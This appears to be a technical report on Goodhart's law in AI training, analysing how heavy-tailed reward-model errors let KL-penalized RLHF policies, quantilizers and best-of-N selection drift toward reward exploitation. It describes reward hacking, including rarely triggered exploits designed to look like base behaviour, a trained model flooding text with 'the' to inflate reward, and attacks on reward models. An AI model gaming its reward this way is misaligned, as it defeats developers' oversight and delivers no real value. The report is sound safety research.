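# Heavy-tailed proxy errors and rare catastrophic actions under KL-regularized and quantilized optimization

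## Proxy rewards, base distributions and tails

Developers usually train an AI system to score well on a measure that only approximates what they want. The measure may be a second model's rating of an answer, the points in a game or the balance of a trading account. With enough optimization, the score can keep rising while the result they want stalls or gets worse, a pattern called Goodhart's law. The usual precaution is to keep the system close to behaviour that people already trust. How well this protects against the problem depends on how common very large errors in the score are and how much damage rare actions within the trusted behaviour could do.

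### A score and its error

Write $U$ for the proxy reward, the imperfect score that training pushes up, and $V$ for the true value, which is what the designers want. The proxy error $X$ is the amount by which the score overstates the value, so that

$$U = V + X.$$

Any score $U$ can be split this way, since $X$ is defined as $U - V$. The substantive assumptions come later and concern how large $X$ can get and whether it is independent of $V$.

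*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a small example. OpenAI had trained its models to take on a "Nerdy" personality, using a reward signal meant to favour that style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. If two answers are equally good but the one with a goblin scores higher, $V$ is the same for both and the difference in $U$ is entirely a difference in $X$. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the habit spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting, where the signal had never applied. OpenAI eventually removed the signal and filtered the training data for creature words.

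The error in that case was a modest bonus for a harmless word. Scores are harder to deal with when their error is just as modest on nearly every output but enormous on a few.

### Two ways of staying close

The base distribution is the trusted distribution of actions or outputs from which optimization starts. For a language model, it is normally the model produced by the previous training stage. Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this the reference model. The base distribution can also be a record of human behaviour. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) used recordings of people playing simple games. Developers keep optimization near the base distribution because a score is most reliable on outputs like those they used to fit and check it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes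 keeping outputs in this reliable range as the main purpose of the penalty that developers add to the reward when they train chat models.

That penalty belongs to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect human judgements of answers and fit a reward model to them, and the reward model's score serves as $U$. They then train a policy $\pi$, a rule that gives every possible output a probability, to maximize

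$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the base distribution and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from it. The fraction inside the logarithm is the probability ratio, which is how many times more likely an output is under the optimized policy than under the base distribution. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over the optimized policy's outputs, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

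The KL penalty can be small even when training makes a rare output far more likely. Suppose the base model gives a certain answer one time in a thousand and training raises this to one in ten, leaving the proportions among all other answers unchanged. The probability ratio is 100 and the divergence is about 0.37 nats. If training instead raises an answer from one in a billion to one in a thousand, the ratio is a million but the divergence is only about 0.013 nats, because the divergence averages the log probability ratio over the new policy's outputs, and the new policy still gives that answer rarely. However, any policy that sometimes produces an output the base model never produces has infinite divergence, so the penalty rules it out completely.

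When this objective has a best policy, it can be found by multiplying each output's base probability by $e^{U/\beta}$, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) compares this policy with alternatives. Raising an output's score by $\beta$ multiplies its weight by about 2.7, and the total factor has no upper limit. In practice, developers often adjust $\beta$ during training to keep the divergence near a target. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that training on verifiable rewards, such as whether a program passes its tests, also uses regularization, but with different best practices.

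Quantilization is the other way to stay close to the base distribution. A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by proxy reward, discards all but the top fraction $q$ of the base distribution's probability, and samples from what remains in the original proportions. With $q = 0.01$, every action clearly above the cutoff becomes 100 times as likely as before, and every action below it becomes impossible. At $q = 1$ the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As $q$ shrinks towards zero, it becomes an ordinary maximizer restricted to actions that the base distribution might have produced. No action's probability can rise by more than a factor of $1/q$. This is the main contrast with the KL penalty, which limits the average logarithm of the probability ratios but does not cap individual ratios.

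Best-of-N is the version that people run on language models. The developer draws $N$ answers from the base model, scores them all and keeps the highest. This doesn't change the model's weights, so it also works on models available only through a commercial interface. Best-of-100 resembles a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$, but its cutoff is soft because about 37% of the time none of the 100 draws falls in the top 1%, and the procedure returns a lower-scoring answer. Best-of-N also limits the probability ratio. An answer can be chosen only if it is drawn, so no answer can become more than $N$ times as likely as it was under the base model.

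### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution describes how the chance of exceeding a level $x$ changes as $x$ grows. The table compares a standard normal distribution, an exponential distribution with mean 1, and a power law in which the chance of exceeding $x$ is $1/x^3$ for every $x$ above 1. Their standard deviations are similar, at 1, 1 and about 0.87.

| Distribution | Chance of exceeding 10 | Chance of exceeding 100 | Average of the values above 100 |
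|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | about $8 \times 10^{-24}$ | about $10^{-2174}$ | 100.01 |
| Exponential | about $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | about $4 \times 10^{-44}$ | 101 |
| Power law | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 150 |

Under the power law, a value above 100 is a thousand times rarer than a value above 10. Under the exponential it is about $10^{39}$ times rarer, and under the normal distribution it is far rarer still. The last column matters as much, and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) draws attention to the property behind it. Once an exponential variable has passed some level, it exceeds that level by the same amount on average, however high the level is, whereas a power-law variable's average overshoot grows in proportion to the level.

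A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than every exponential, and light if it shrinks at least as fast as some exponential. In symbols, $X$ has a heavy upper tail when

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx} \Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0.$$

The exponential distribution therefore counts as light-tailed. Power laws are heavy-tailed, but so are some distributions that fall off faster than any power law, such as the lognormal and those with tails like $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$. If two independent quantities from the same heavy-tailed distribution have a very large sum, most likely one of them is extreme and the other is ordinary. A proxy reward is also a sum, of value and error, and which of the two has the heavier tail affects whether a very high proxy reward comes mainly from value or from error.

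Whether a proxy's error is heavy-tailed depends on the base distribution, so the same reward model can have a light-tailed error on one model's outputs and a heavy-tailed error on another's. A language model with a limited output length can produce only finitely many texts, so their scores have a maximum and cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers. Hsu and colleagues instead scale scores to lie between 0 and 1 and use "heavy tail" to mean that many outputs score near the maximum.

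Ordinary validation reveals little about the tails of a proxy's error. As El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain, if error and true value are independent, the correlation between proxy reward and true value depends only on the variances of value and error. Two proxies, one with normal errors and the other with power-law errors, can both have a 0.99 correlation with true value, and a moderate sample may not distinguish them. Optimization will expose the difference because it selects for outcomes in the tail.

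### No gain and harm

A huge proxy error can come from an extreme score or an extreme true value. On a task where ordinary outputs have scores and true values between 0 and 10, one strange output might have a score of 1,000 and a true value of 0, and another a score of 8 and a true value of −992. The proxy error, the score minus the true value, is 1,000 in both cases.

A worthless output with an enormous score is a familiar kind of exploit. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a 2024 post that preceded the paper by Kwa and colleagues, mentions systems that exploit a physics simulator to create values thousands of times greater than normal. It also gives the hypothetical example of an agent that maximizes its expected wealth through a tiny chance of hacking its own bank account, which would make the balance astronomical without making the operators any richer. Optimization effort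 goes toward such outputs because of their scores instead of toward anything useful, so true value ends up about where it was under the base distribution.

An output with an ordinary score and a terrible true value causes a different problem. *New paper*, a 2015 notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, gives the example of a system tasked with making money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. The profit may look like any other good profit. Optimization makes such an action more likely, along with everything else that scores well, even though it does not select for the damage. The result is harm, with true value far below what the base distribution would have delivered. This kind of error is a hidden cost, meaning a proxy error that is never negative, and the quantilizer's guarantee concerns errors of this form.

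A developer looking at the rewards would see enormous scores but could miss hidden damage, because $U$ stays ordinary while $V$ plunges. The upper tail of the error is then the lower tail of the true value with its sign reversed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang raise this possibility for deployed algorithms, but they caution that it is speculative and that their theorems, which mostly assume error and value are independent, do not cover it. A light-tailed histogram of rewards is therefore some evidence against enormous scores but almost none against hidden damage. The two problems can also occur together. An agent that inflated its wealth by causing hyperinflation, for example, would get an enormous score while doing enormous damage.

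The term "catastrophic Goodhart" can mislead, because it names the no-gain case, in which proxy reward rises without limit while true value stays no higher than under the base distribution. When Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa introduced the term in *When is Goodhart catastrophic* (2023), a reader objected that ending up where one started is hardly a catastrophe, and that a company might even find the result reassuring. They replied that they had in mind "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model that completely loses one skill while learning another. They added that a base model nobody has yet aligned is a poor place to end up, and that for a very capable system it might be a disastrous one. The reply is fair, but it makes the seriousness of the no-gain case depend on the quality of the base distribution. If the base is safe, no gain is a waste of effort. El-Mhamdi and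 Hoang separate a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimization is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful, but their "harmful" can mean merely that true value falls back from an earlier peak to its unoptimized level, which this report still counts as no gain.

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, did the first formal work, motivated by concern about harm. Taylor proposed quantilizers in a post on 28 September 2015, the earliest listed on LessWrong's *Quantilization* page. Taylor wanted to limit how much a system could lose relative to its base distribution, even if the proxy's errors fell in the worst possible places. An AAAI-16 workshop paper followed, and a second post in January 2016 tied the idea to Goodhart's law.

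Thomas and Kwa asked instead when optimizing a flawed score improves on the base distribution. Their 2023 post modelled optimization as selecting outputs above a score threshold, with errors independent of true value. Their 2024 post replaced the threshold with a KL penalty and dropped the independence assumption for its main negative result. With Adrià Garriga-Alonso, they developed the posts into the paper they presented at NeurIPS in December 2024. Later research has turned to remedies and more precise predictions. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large probability ratios more heavily, and *Whether or Where?* (2026) examines how the tails of the score distribution determine what best-of-N converges to.

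## Why a KL penalty fails when proxy errors are heavy-tailed

According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a KL penalty to keep the trained model close to a reference model. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail to limit the damage from reward errors when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base distribution. For any target expected proxy reward and any positive limit on KL divergence, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit. That policy behaves like the base model almost all the time but very rarely produces an output with an enormous proxy reward.

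### Theorem 1: a large mean for almost no divergence

Theorem 1 of the paper is about the distribution of a single number, such as a score. Let $Q$ be the heavy-tailed distribution of scores under the base model, with a finite mean, and let $\bar F(t)$ be the probability under $Q$ of a score above $t$. For a constant $c$ and a threshold $t > c$, let $P_t$ be the distribution formed from $Q$ by multiplying the probability of every score above $t$ by one common factor, so that their total probability is $c/t$. A second factor, slightly below 1, shrinks the probability of every other score so that the total is still 1.

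This moves a probability of $c/t - \bar F(t)$ from below the threshold to above it. Suppose for convenience that the base mean is zero. Scores above $t$ average more than $t$, and the remaining scores average less than zero, so each unit of probability moved adds more than $t$ to the mean. Writing $\mu(P_t)$ for the new mean,

$$\mu(P_t) > t\left(\frac{c}{t} - \bar F(t)\right) = c - t\bar F(t).$$

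For any distribution with a finite mean, $t\bar F(t)$ goes to zero as $t$ grows. The mean therefore rises by at least about $c$, however high the threshold is.

The KL divergence is easy to write down because $P_t$ has only two probability ratios, one on each side of the threshold:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_t \,\|\, Q) = \left(1 - \frac{c}{t}\right)\log\frac{1 - c/t}{1 - \bar F(t)} + \frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}.$$

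The first term goes to zero, since $c/t$ and $\bar F(t)$ both do. The second term is at most $(c/t)\log(1/\bar F(t))$, because $c/t$ is less than 1. For any $a > 0$, a heavy tail eventually stays above $e^{-at}$, so $\log(1/\bar F(t))$ is eventually less than $at$ and the second term is less than $ac$. Since this holds for every $a > 0$, the divergence goes to zero. Choosing $c$ larger than the target for the mean, and then $t$ large enough that the divergence fits the budget, completes the proof.

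For the same power law as before, with tail $x^{-3}$ and a mean of 1.5, setting $c = 10$ and $t = 10{,}000$ raises the probability of a score above 10,000 from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-3}$, a factor of a billion. Scores above 10,000 average 15,000, so the mean rises by about 15. The billionfold increase adds $10^{-3} \times \log 10^9$, or about 0.021 nats, to the KL divergence, and the slightly lower probability of all other scores subtracts 0.001, for a total of about 0.02 nats.

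If we raise the threshold to 1,000,000, the probability of exceeding it goes from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-5}$. The mean again rises by about 15, but the divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. The divergence is smaller than before, even though the probability ratio is now ten trillion, because the new policy produces these outputs a hundred times less often.

The table applies the same recipe to four base distributions, raising the chance of exceeding $t$ to $10/t$ each time.

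| Base chance of exceeding $x$ | Rise in mean, $t = 10{,}000$ | KL (nats), $t = 10{,}000$ | KL (nats), $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, $x^{-3}$ | 15 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
| $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$ | 10.2 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Exponential, $e^{-x}$ | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Standard normal | 10 | 50,000 | 5,000,000 |

The divergence is roughly $(c/t)\log(1/\bar F(t))$, so it goes to zero as $t$ grows only if the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$. The logarithm grows like $3\log t$ for the power law and like $\sqrt{t}$ for the second distribution. For the exponential it equals $t$, and the divergence settles at about $c$ nats. The boundary between heavy and light tails therefore lies at the exponential.

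A stronger penalty doesn't help against a heavy tail. With $\beta = 100$, the power-law policy with threshold $t = 10{,}000$ has a penalty of about 2 and a gain of 15, and raising the threshold to 1,000,000 cuts the penalty to about 0.03.

### From scores to text

Developers penalize the divergence between policies, which can be much larger than the divergence between their score distributions. Two models can have the same distribution of scores while writing completely different texts. Theorem 3 extends the result to language models by changing each text's probability according to its score alone.

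The new distribution multiplies the base model's probability by one constant for every text that scores above $t$ and by another for every other text. The scores then follow $P_t$ exactly. Texts with the same score keep their relative probabilities from the base model, so the divergence between the two distributions over texts equals the divergence between their score distributions. A policy that picks one token at a time can reproduce the new distribution by giving each next token the probability it has under that distribution, given the text so far. The policy's per-token divergences from the base model, added up along the text, equal the divergence between the two distributions over texts.

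The changes at each step can be small. If a 100-token answer becomes a billion times more likely, each of its tokens becomes only about 1.23 times more likely on average (a geometric mean).

The proof relies on two features of text generation: appending a token has only one possible result, and the reward depends only on the finished text. By contrast, an agent trading on a real market can change how often it makes a certain trade, but it can't make a lucky price movement more likely. If its heavy-tailed rewards come from luck, there may be no policy that reweights them as Theorem 3 requires. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* leaves random environments for later work.

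Corollary 1 adds true value to this analysis. If true value is light-tailed under the base distribution, a policy with a very small KL divergence can change its average only slightly (Theorem 2, explained below). If errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed while true value stays light-tailed, there are policies whose expected proxy reward goes to infinity while their expected true value approaches a level no higher than the base model's. For example, if true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.02 nats can move its average by at most 0.2, and 0.0003 nats by at most about 0.024. The proxy reward in the power-law example rises by 15 in both cases. The corollary doesn't require error and true value to be independent.

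If true value is heavy-tailed too, this protection disappears. Expected true value "could even go to minus infinity", according to the post. Suppose that every output scoring above 10,000 has a true value equal to minus its score. The policy in the example then raises proxy reward by about 15 and lowers true value by about 15, still with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, and a larger $c$ can make both changes arbitrarily large. If outputs with enormous scores are instead enormously valuable, the same construction raises true value without limit. When both proxy error and true value are heavy-tailed, a small KL divergence therefore gives almost no information about the outcome, which depends on the true value of the highest-scoring outputs.

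### Why there is no optimal policy

The best-policy formula, which weights outputs by $e^{U/\beta}$ and rescales, works only if the average of $e^{U/\beta}$ under the base policy is finite, because the rescaling divides by that average (Dymetman, 2026, *Exponential families from a single KL identity*). *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) identifies this average as the moment generating function of the reward. It is finite whenever the reward has an upper bound, but it can also be finite without one, as when the reward is normally distributed.

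A heavy tail fails the condition for every $\beta$. Under the power law, the density at $x$ is $3x^{-4}$, so the formula gives scores near $x$ a weight proportional to $x^{-4}e^{x/\beta}$. This weight shrinks until $x$ reaches $4\beta$, then grows without bound. The total weight is infinite, so the weights can't be rescaled into probabilities. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 1,000 only moves the point where growth begins from 4 to 4,000.

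Theorem 1 leads to the same conclusion without the formula. A policy with expected reward above $M$ and divergence below $\epsilon$ has penalized reward above $M - \beta\epsilon$. Since $M$ can be arbitrarily large, the objective has no maximum.

A real language model's scores have a maximum, so an optimal policy does exist and the formula for it is valid again. But if the scores follow the power law up to a maximum of 10,000 and $\beta = 1$, that policy puts nearly all its probability on outputs with scores close to the maximum. Nobody would want this policy if those scores are errors.

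### What changes when tails are light

Theorem 2 is the light-tailed counterpart of Theorem 1. If a quantity is light-tailed under $Q$ and the divergence is bounded, its mean under $P$ is bounded too, and the rise in the mean goes to zero with the divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove this with Lagrange multipliers. There is a shorter proof from the Gibbs variational principle, which Dymetman derives from the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. Let $\psi(\lambda)$ be the logarithm of the base average of $e^{\lambda(V - \mu_Q)}$, where $\mu_Q$ is the base mean. For any $\lambda > 0$ at which $\psi$ is finite,

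$$\mu_P - \mu_Q \;\le\; \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) + \psi(\lambda)}{\lambda}.$$

A light upper tail guarantees that some such $\lambda$ exists, which gives the bound on the mean. As $\lambda$ shrinks, $\psi(\lambda)/\lambda$ goes to zero, so choosing a small $\lambda$ and a divergence much smaller than $\lambda$ makes the right side arbitrarily small. The inequality limits only increases, so Corollary 1 guarantees only a level "no higher" than the base and allows a much lower one. Limiting decreases as well requires applying the inequality to $-V$, which requires the lower tail of true value to be light.

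For a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best $\lambda$ gives a maximum gain of $\sqrt{2\sigma^2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves this limit for every reward whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. At 0.02 nats, the limit is 0.2 standard deviations. An exponential base with mean 1 allows a gain of about 0.21, whereas the power law allowed 15 and could have allowed any other number. As Mroueh points out, the limit comes from the tails of the reward under the reference policy, so a better training algorithm can't exceed it.

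Theorem 2 limits gains, including good ones. Theorem 4 gives conditions under which the expected true value under the optimal policy goes to infinity as $\beta$ goes to zero. As printed, the conditions are that $U = X + V$, $X$ and $V$ are both light-tailed, $V$ has no upper bound, and $U$ has a continuous distribution.

These assumptions are not sufficient because the statement omits independence between error and value, which the paper's discussion section says the theorem needs. For a counterexample, let $V$ be standard normal and let $X = -2V$. Both are light-tailed, $V$ is unbounded and $U = -V$ is continuous. But the optimal policy makes outputs with low true value more likely, and expected true value is $-1/\beta$, which goes to minus infinity as the penalty weakens.

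The other missing condition is that the tails must be light enough for an optimal policy to exist at every small $\beta$. An exponential tail doesn't meet it. If the error $X$ has tail $e^{-x}$, the base average of $e^{X/\beta}$ is finite only for $\beta$ above 1. The exponential row of the table shows the same limit, because a gain of 10 there requires about 10 nats of KL divergence. When $\beta$ is below 1, the gain grows faster than the KL penalty, so the objective has no maximum.

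Let the true value $V$ be standard normal, and let the error $X$ be independent of $V$ and exponential with mean 1. Under the optimal policy, expected true value is $1/\beta$ and expected error is $\beta/(\beta - 1)$. As $\beta$ falls towards 1, expected error grows without bound while expected true value rises only towards 1.

| $\beta$ | Expected true value | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
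| 1.1 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 1.01 | 0.99 | 101 |
| 1.001 | 0.999 | 1,001 |

Proxy reward goes to infinity while true value stays below 1. True value still ends up higher than under the base distribution, so this isn't catastrophic Goodhart, but it falls far short of the unlimited improvement in the theorem. According to *Whether or Where?*, the true value of best-of-N also levels off under exponential errors, whereas heavy-tailed errors bring it back down to the base average. By Theorem 2, limiting the divergence itself still works with exponential tails, and the problem arises only when the divergence is penalized instead and the penalty per nat is too small.

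With both conditions added, the theorem has a short proof. Suppose $X$ and $V$ are independent and the base averages of $e^{\lambda X}$ and $e^{\lambda V}$ are finite for every $\lambda > 0$, as they are for normal distributions. The weight $e^{(X+V)/\beta}$ is the product of $e^{X/\beta}$ and $e^{V/\beta}$, so $V$ has the same distribution under the optimal policy as it would if there were no error. As $\beta$ goes to zero, that distribution concentrates on ever higher true values. The proof works even if $U$ is not continuous. Because it requires independence, which Kwa and colleagues say real rewards seem to violate, the favourable result rests on a stronger assumption than the unfavourable one.

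### Whether training would find these policies

Theorems 1 and 3 prove that bad policies with tiny divergences exist, but not that training finds them. Under the standard objective with a fixed $\beta$, there is good reason to expect training to find other policies. In the earlier power-law example, producing outputs that score above 10,000 one time in a thousand raises the expected proxy reward by 15 and adds 0.02 nats of divergence. Producing them every time raises it by about 15,000 and adds about 28 nats, so with $\beta = 1$ the second policy scores much higher on the objective. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence will both go to infinity, which could allow true value to grow as well. This is easiest to see when error and value are independent. The penalty per nat stays at $\beta$ however large the errors become, so the policy can still improve the objective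 by diverging somewhat to produce better outputs.

A fixed KL target removes that incentive because the policy must divide a fixed number of nats between better outputs and more extreme errors. The authors describe a toy model in which a system can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the reward and how severe each exploit is. They argue that once expected reward is large, the system loses much less reward by giving up quality than by exploiting less often, and they think true value probably ends up near the base level.

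Suppose that errors follow the power law, the KL target is 10 nats, quality is independent of error and normal with a standard deviation of 1, and outputs with errors above $10^{12}$ are available. If the policy uses all 10 nats to favor those outputs, it can produce them about 12.5% of the time. Using 2 of the 10 nats to improve quality instead would raise true value by 2 but lower expected proxy reward by almost $4 \times 10^{10}$. An optimizer that maximizes only proxy reward would therefore use almost none of the 10 nats on quality. The resulting policy would be easy to detect, though, because about one output in eight would be an exploit.

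A saturating objective favours policies that are harder to detect. Suppose training maximizes $\sigma(\mathbb{E}[U]) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, where $\sigma$ is a bounded increasing function such as a sigmoid. Once the average reward reaches around 15, a sigmoid is within a millionth of its maximum, so almost all further improvement has to come from reducing the divergence. Moving the threshold from 10,000 to 1,000,000 does this without lowering the average reward. Near-optimal policies therefore have almost no divergence, and by Theorem 2 their true value stays near the base level if true value is light-tailed. This happens only when $\sigma$ is applied to the average reward. Bounding each output's score separately removes the heavy tail, and the authors recommend it as one way to prevent the problem.

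Such a policy could be difficult to detect from its actions alone because it nearly always acts like the base model, according to the authors' post. It would be easier to detect from a record of its rewards. In the first power-law example, one output in a thousand scores above 10,000 while the base average is 1.5, so a developer who looked for outliers during training would find them quickly.

Training must also encounter these outputs. An output type with a base probability of $10^{-12}$ has about a one-in-a-million chance of appearing among a million samples. An algorithm that learns from its own samples will rarely find such an output directly, but it can reach one gradually if milder versions of the exploit are common and each step towards the extreme raises the reward.

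Kwa and colleagues constructed an example of this failure by training Pythia 1B, a small language model, with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They treated a reward model's score as the true value and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. They set a KL target of 0.5 and left rewards unclipped. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later it produced completions with a very large number of them, and the proxy reward passed $10^9$. They caution that the result depends on the training settings and doesn't show that such failures are inevitable. The error was also unusually easy for training to find, because each extra "the" raised the proxy reward. Training would get no such gradual signal toward an isolated string with a huge score.

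*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* reports experiments with a less artificial error. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on scores from a small reward model, using GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. They used a stronger reward model's score as a proxy for true value. To make the tail heavier, they raised the absolute value of each training score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign, which leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. With a KL penalty of fixed weight, the training reward generally kept rising as the model moved away from its starting point, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. Penalties based on Rényi divergence gave steadier results.

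The ranking never changed, so the collapse must come from the sizes of the scores. But heavier tails may not be the whole explanation. Raising a score of 3 to the 8th power gives 6,561, and if the penalty's weight stays at 1, the penalty may also have become weaker relative to the scores.

In another experiment, the researchers left the scores unaltered and trained a model to attack a frozen reward model by feeding it token sequences directly, without the prompt. The attack itself produced unusually large rewards. Under a KL penalty, the reward from the attacked model kept rising, while a separate reward model's score rose and then fell. Training can therefore find extreme errors that nobody planted, at least when the setup gives it direct access to the reward model's weak points. In both experiments, the stand-in for true value improved at first and fell only after the policy had moved further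 from its starting point. This differs from Theorem 1, which concerns policies with near-zero divergence.

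## What selecting the top-scoring outputs gains under different error tails

Quantilizers and best-of-N cap the probability ratio at $1/q$ and $N$ respectively, which rules out billionfold increases in any output's probability. They still choose outputs by score, and the score includes errors. Whether this raises true value depends on the tails of the errors and on how the errors vary with true value.

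Kwa and colleagues study a rule that keeps only outputs with a proxy reward of at least $t$ and samples from them in proportion to their base probabilities. This is a quantilizer whose cutoff is a score instead of a fraction. Best-of-N with a large $N$ behaves similarly, since its output is in the top $3/N$ of the base distribution about 95% of the time. A high threshold therefore corresponds to a small $q$ or a large $N$.

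### High value or a large error

Suppose that error and true value are independent. An output with true value $v$ passes the threshold if its error is at least $t - v$. Compared with an output of true value 0, it is more likely to pass by a factor of

$$\frac{\bar F_X(t-v)}{\bar F_X(t)},$$

where $\bar F_X(x)$ is the chance that the error exceeds $x$. The table gives this factor for an output with a true value of 2.

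| Error distribution | $t = 10$ | $t = 100$ | $t = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, tail $x^{-3}$ | 1.95 | 1.06 | 1.006 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Standard normal | about $8 \times 10^7$ | about $10^{86}$ | about $10^{868}$ |

With power-law errors, the advantage of a higher true value disappears as the score threshold rises. A score above 1,000 requires an error above 1,000 if the true value is 0, or above 998 if it is 2, and errors above 998 are hardly more common than errors above 1,000. With normal errors, errors above 998 are far more common than errors above 1,000, so a high score is strong evidence of a high true value.

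If true value is standard normal and errors follow the power law, about one output in a thousand scores above 10, and these outputs have an average true value of about 0.31. About one in a million scores above 100, and their average true value is only 0.03.

Theorem 5 of the paper gives conditions under which this average returns all the way to the base level. It requires independence, a finite mean for $V$, and a subexponential error, which means that for large $x$ the sum of two independent errors is about twice as likely to exceed $x$ as a single error. This is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and power laws and lognormal distributions satisfy it. The theorem also requires $t^p \bar F_V(t)/\bar F_X(t)$ to go to zero for some $p > 1$, so the tail of true value must be lighter than the error's by more than a factor of $t$.

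The proof divides the passing outputs into groups by true value. Nearly all of them have ordinary true values, and over that range the factor above is close to 1, so selection barely changes their average true value. Very bad outputs are too rare to matter. Outputs that combine a fairly large true value with a fairly large error are also too rare, because a huge sum is more likely to come from one huge error. Outputs whose true value alone comes close to $t$ are too rare as well, because true value has a lighter tail than error.

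Theorem 6 covers errors with very light tails. If $\bar F_X(t+1)/\bar F_X(t)$ goes to zero as the selection threshold $t$ rises, and true value is independent of the error, has a finite mean and has no upper limit, then the average true value of the selected outputs goes to infinity. For any level $c$, an output with true value below $c$ needs an error above $t - c$ to be selected, while one with true value above $c + 1$ needs only an error above $t - c - 1$. Errors above the higher bound become vanishingly rare relative to errors above the lower one, so the share of selected outputs with true value below $c$ goes to zero for every $c$.

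Neither theorem covers exponential errors. Their factor stays at $e^v$ however high the threshold is, so stricter selection raises average true value only up to a point. With standard normal true value and exponential errors of mean 1, that average approaches 1, the same ceiling as under the KL penalty in the earlier example. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate the plateau for true value uniform between 0 and 1. If the exponential error has a mean of 0.1, selecting the top 10% raises average true value from 0.5 to 0.90, and selecting more strictly adds nothing. If the error's mean is 1, the plateau is only 0.58.

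El-Mhamdi and Hoang also explain why power-law errors cause a decline instead of a plateau. Under the $x^{-3}$ power law, outputs that score above 10 have an average score of 15 if their true value is 0, but only 14.5 if it is 1. The worse outputs need a larger minimum error to pass the threshold, and the amount by which a power-law error exceeds that minimum is, on average, proportional to it. Raising the threshold therefore removes a larger proportion of the better outputs.

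If true value has a heavier tail than the error, a very high score most likely comes from a very high true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove for independent power laws that the correlation between proxy reward and true value among the top outputs then approaches 1. Heavy-tailed errors are therefore a problem for selection only when their tail is at least as heavy as that of true value.

True value may not start to decline until $N$ is large. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-N for $N$ up to 65,536, with errors independent of true value. In most runs, true value's standard deviation was twice the error's. With normal errors, true value rose throughout. They also tried lognormal errors and errors from Student-t distributions, which are bell-shaped but have power-law tails that get lighter as their degrees-of-freedom parameter increases. In five of the six combinations with these errors, true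 value rose at first and began to fall at an $N$ of roughly 100 to 1,000. In the sixth, it peaked only near the largest $N$ tested. With errors from a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, true value never rose significantly above zero.

### Best-of-N and score quantiles

*Whether or Where?* uses an identity that gives the true value of best-of-N at every $N$ from a single curve. Let $g(u)$ be the average true value of base outputs at score quantile $u$, so that $g(0.99)$ is the average at the 99th percentile of scores. If scores have a continuous distribution, the expected true value of best-of-N is

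$$\int_0^1 g(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

The weight is $Nu^{N-1}$ because any of the $N$ draws can score highest, and a draw at quantile $u$ does so if the other $N-1$ all fall below it. At $N = 64$, about 47% of the weight lies above the 99th percentile. A quantilizer's expected true value is the plain average of $g$ over the top fraction $q$. If $g$ approaches a limit as $u$ approaches 1, the expected true values under both methods approach the same limit as $N$ grows and $q$ shrinks.

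The identity depends on scores only through their ranks. Raising every score to the 8th power while keeping its sign, as in the GRPO experiment described earlier, would not change which output best-of-N selects. Neither would taking logarithms of positive power-law scores, although that would give them a light tail. We therefore can't tell from the overall distribution of scores whether best-of-N will fail. The relevant tail is that of the error, on a scale where the score is the true value plus an independent error.

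The curve $g$ also determines the effect of one more sample. The new sample changes the outcome only if it beats the current best, and the change in true value is then the difference in $g$ between their quantiles. Averaging over both draws gives a gain of

$$\int_0^1 u^N(1-u)\, dg(u).$$

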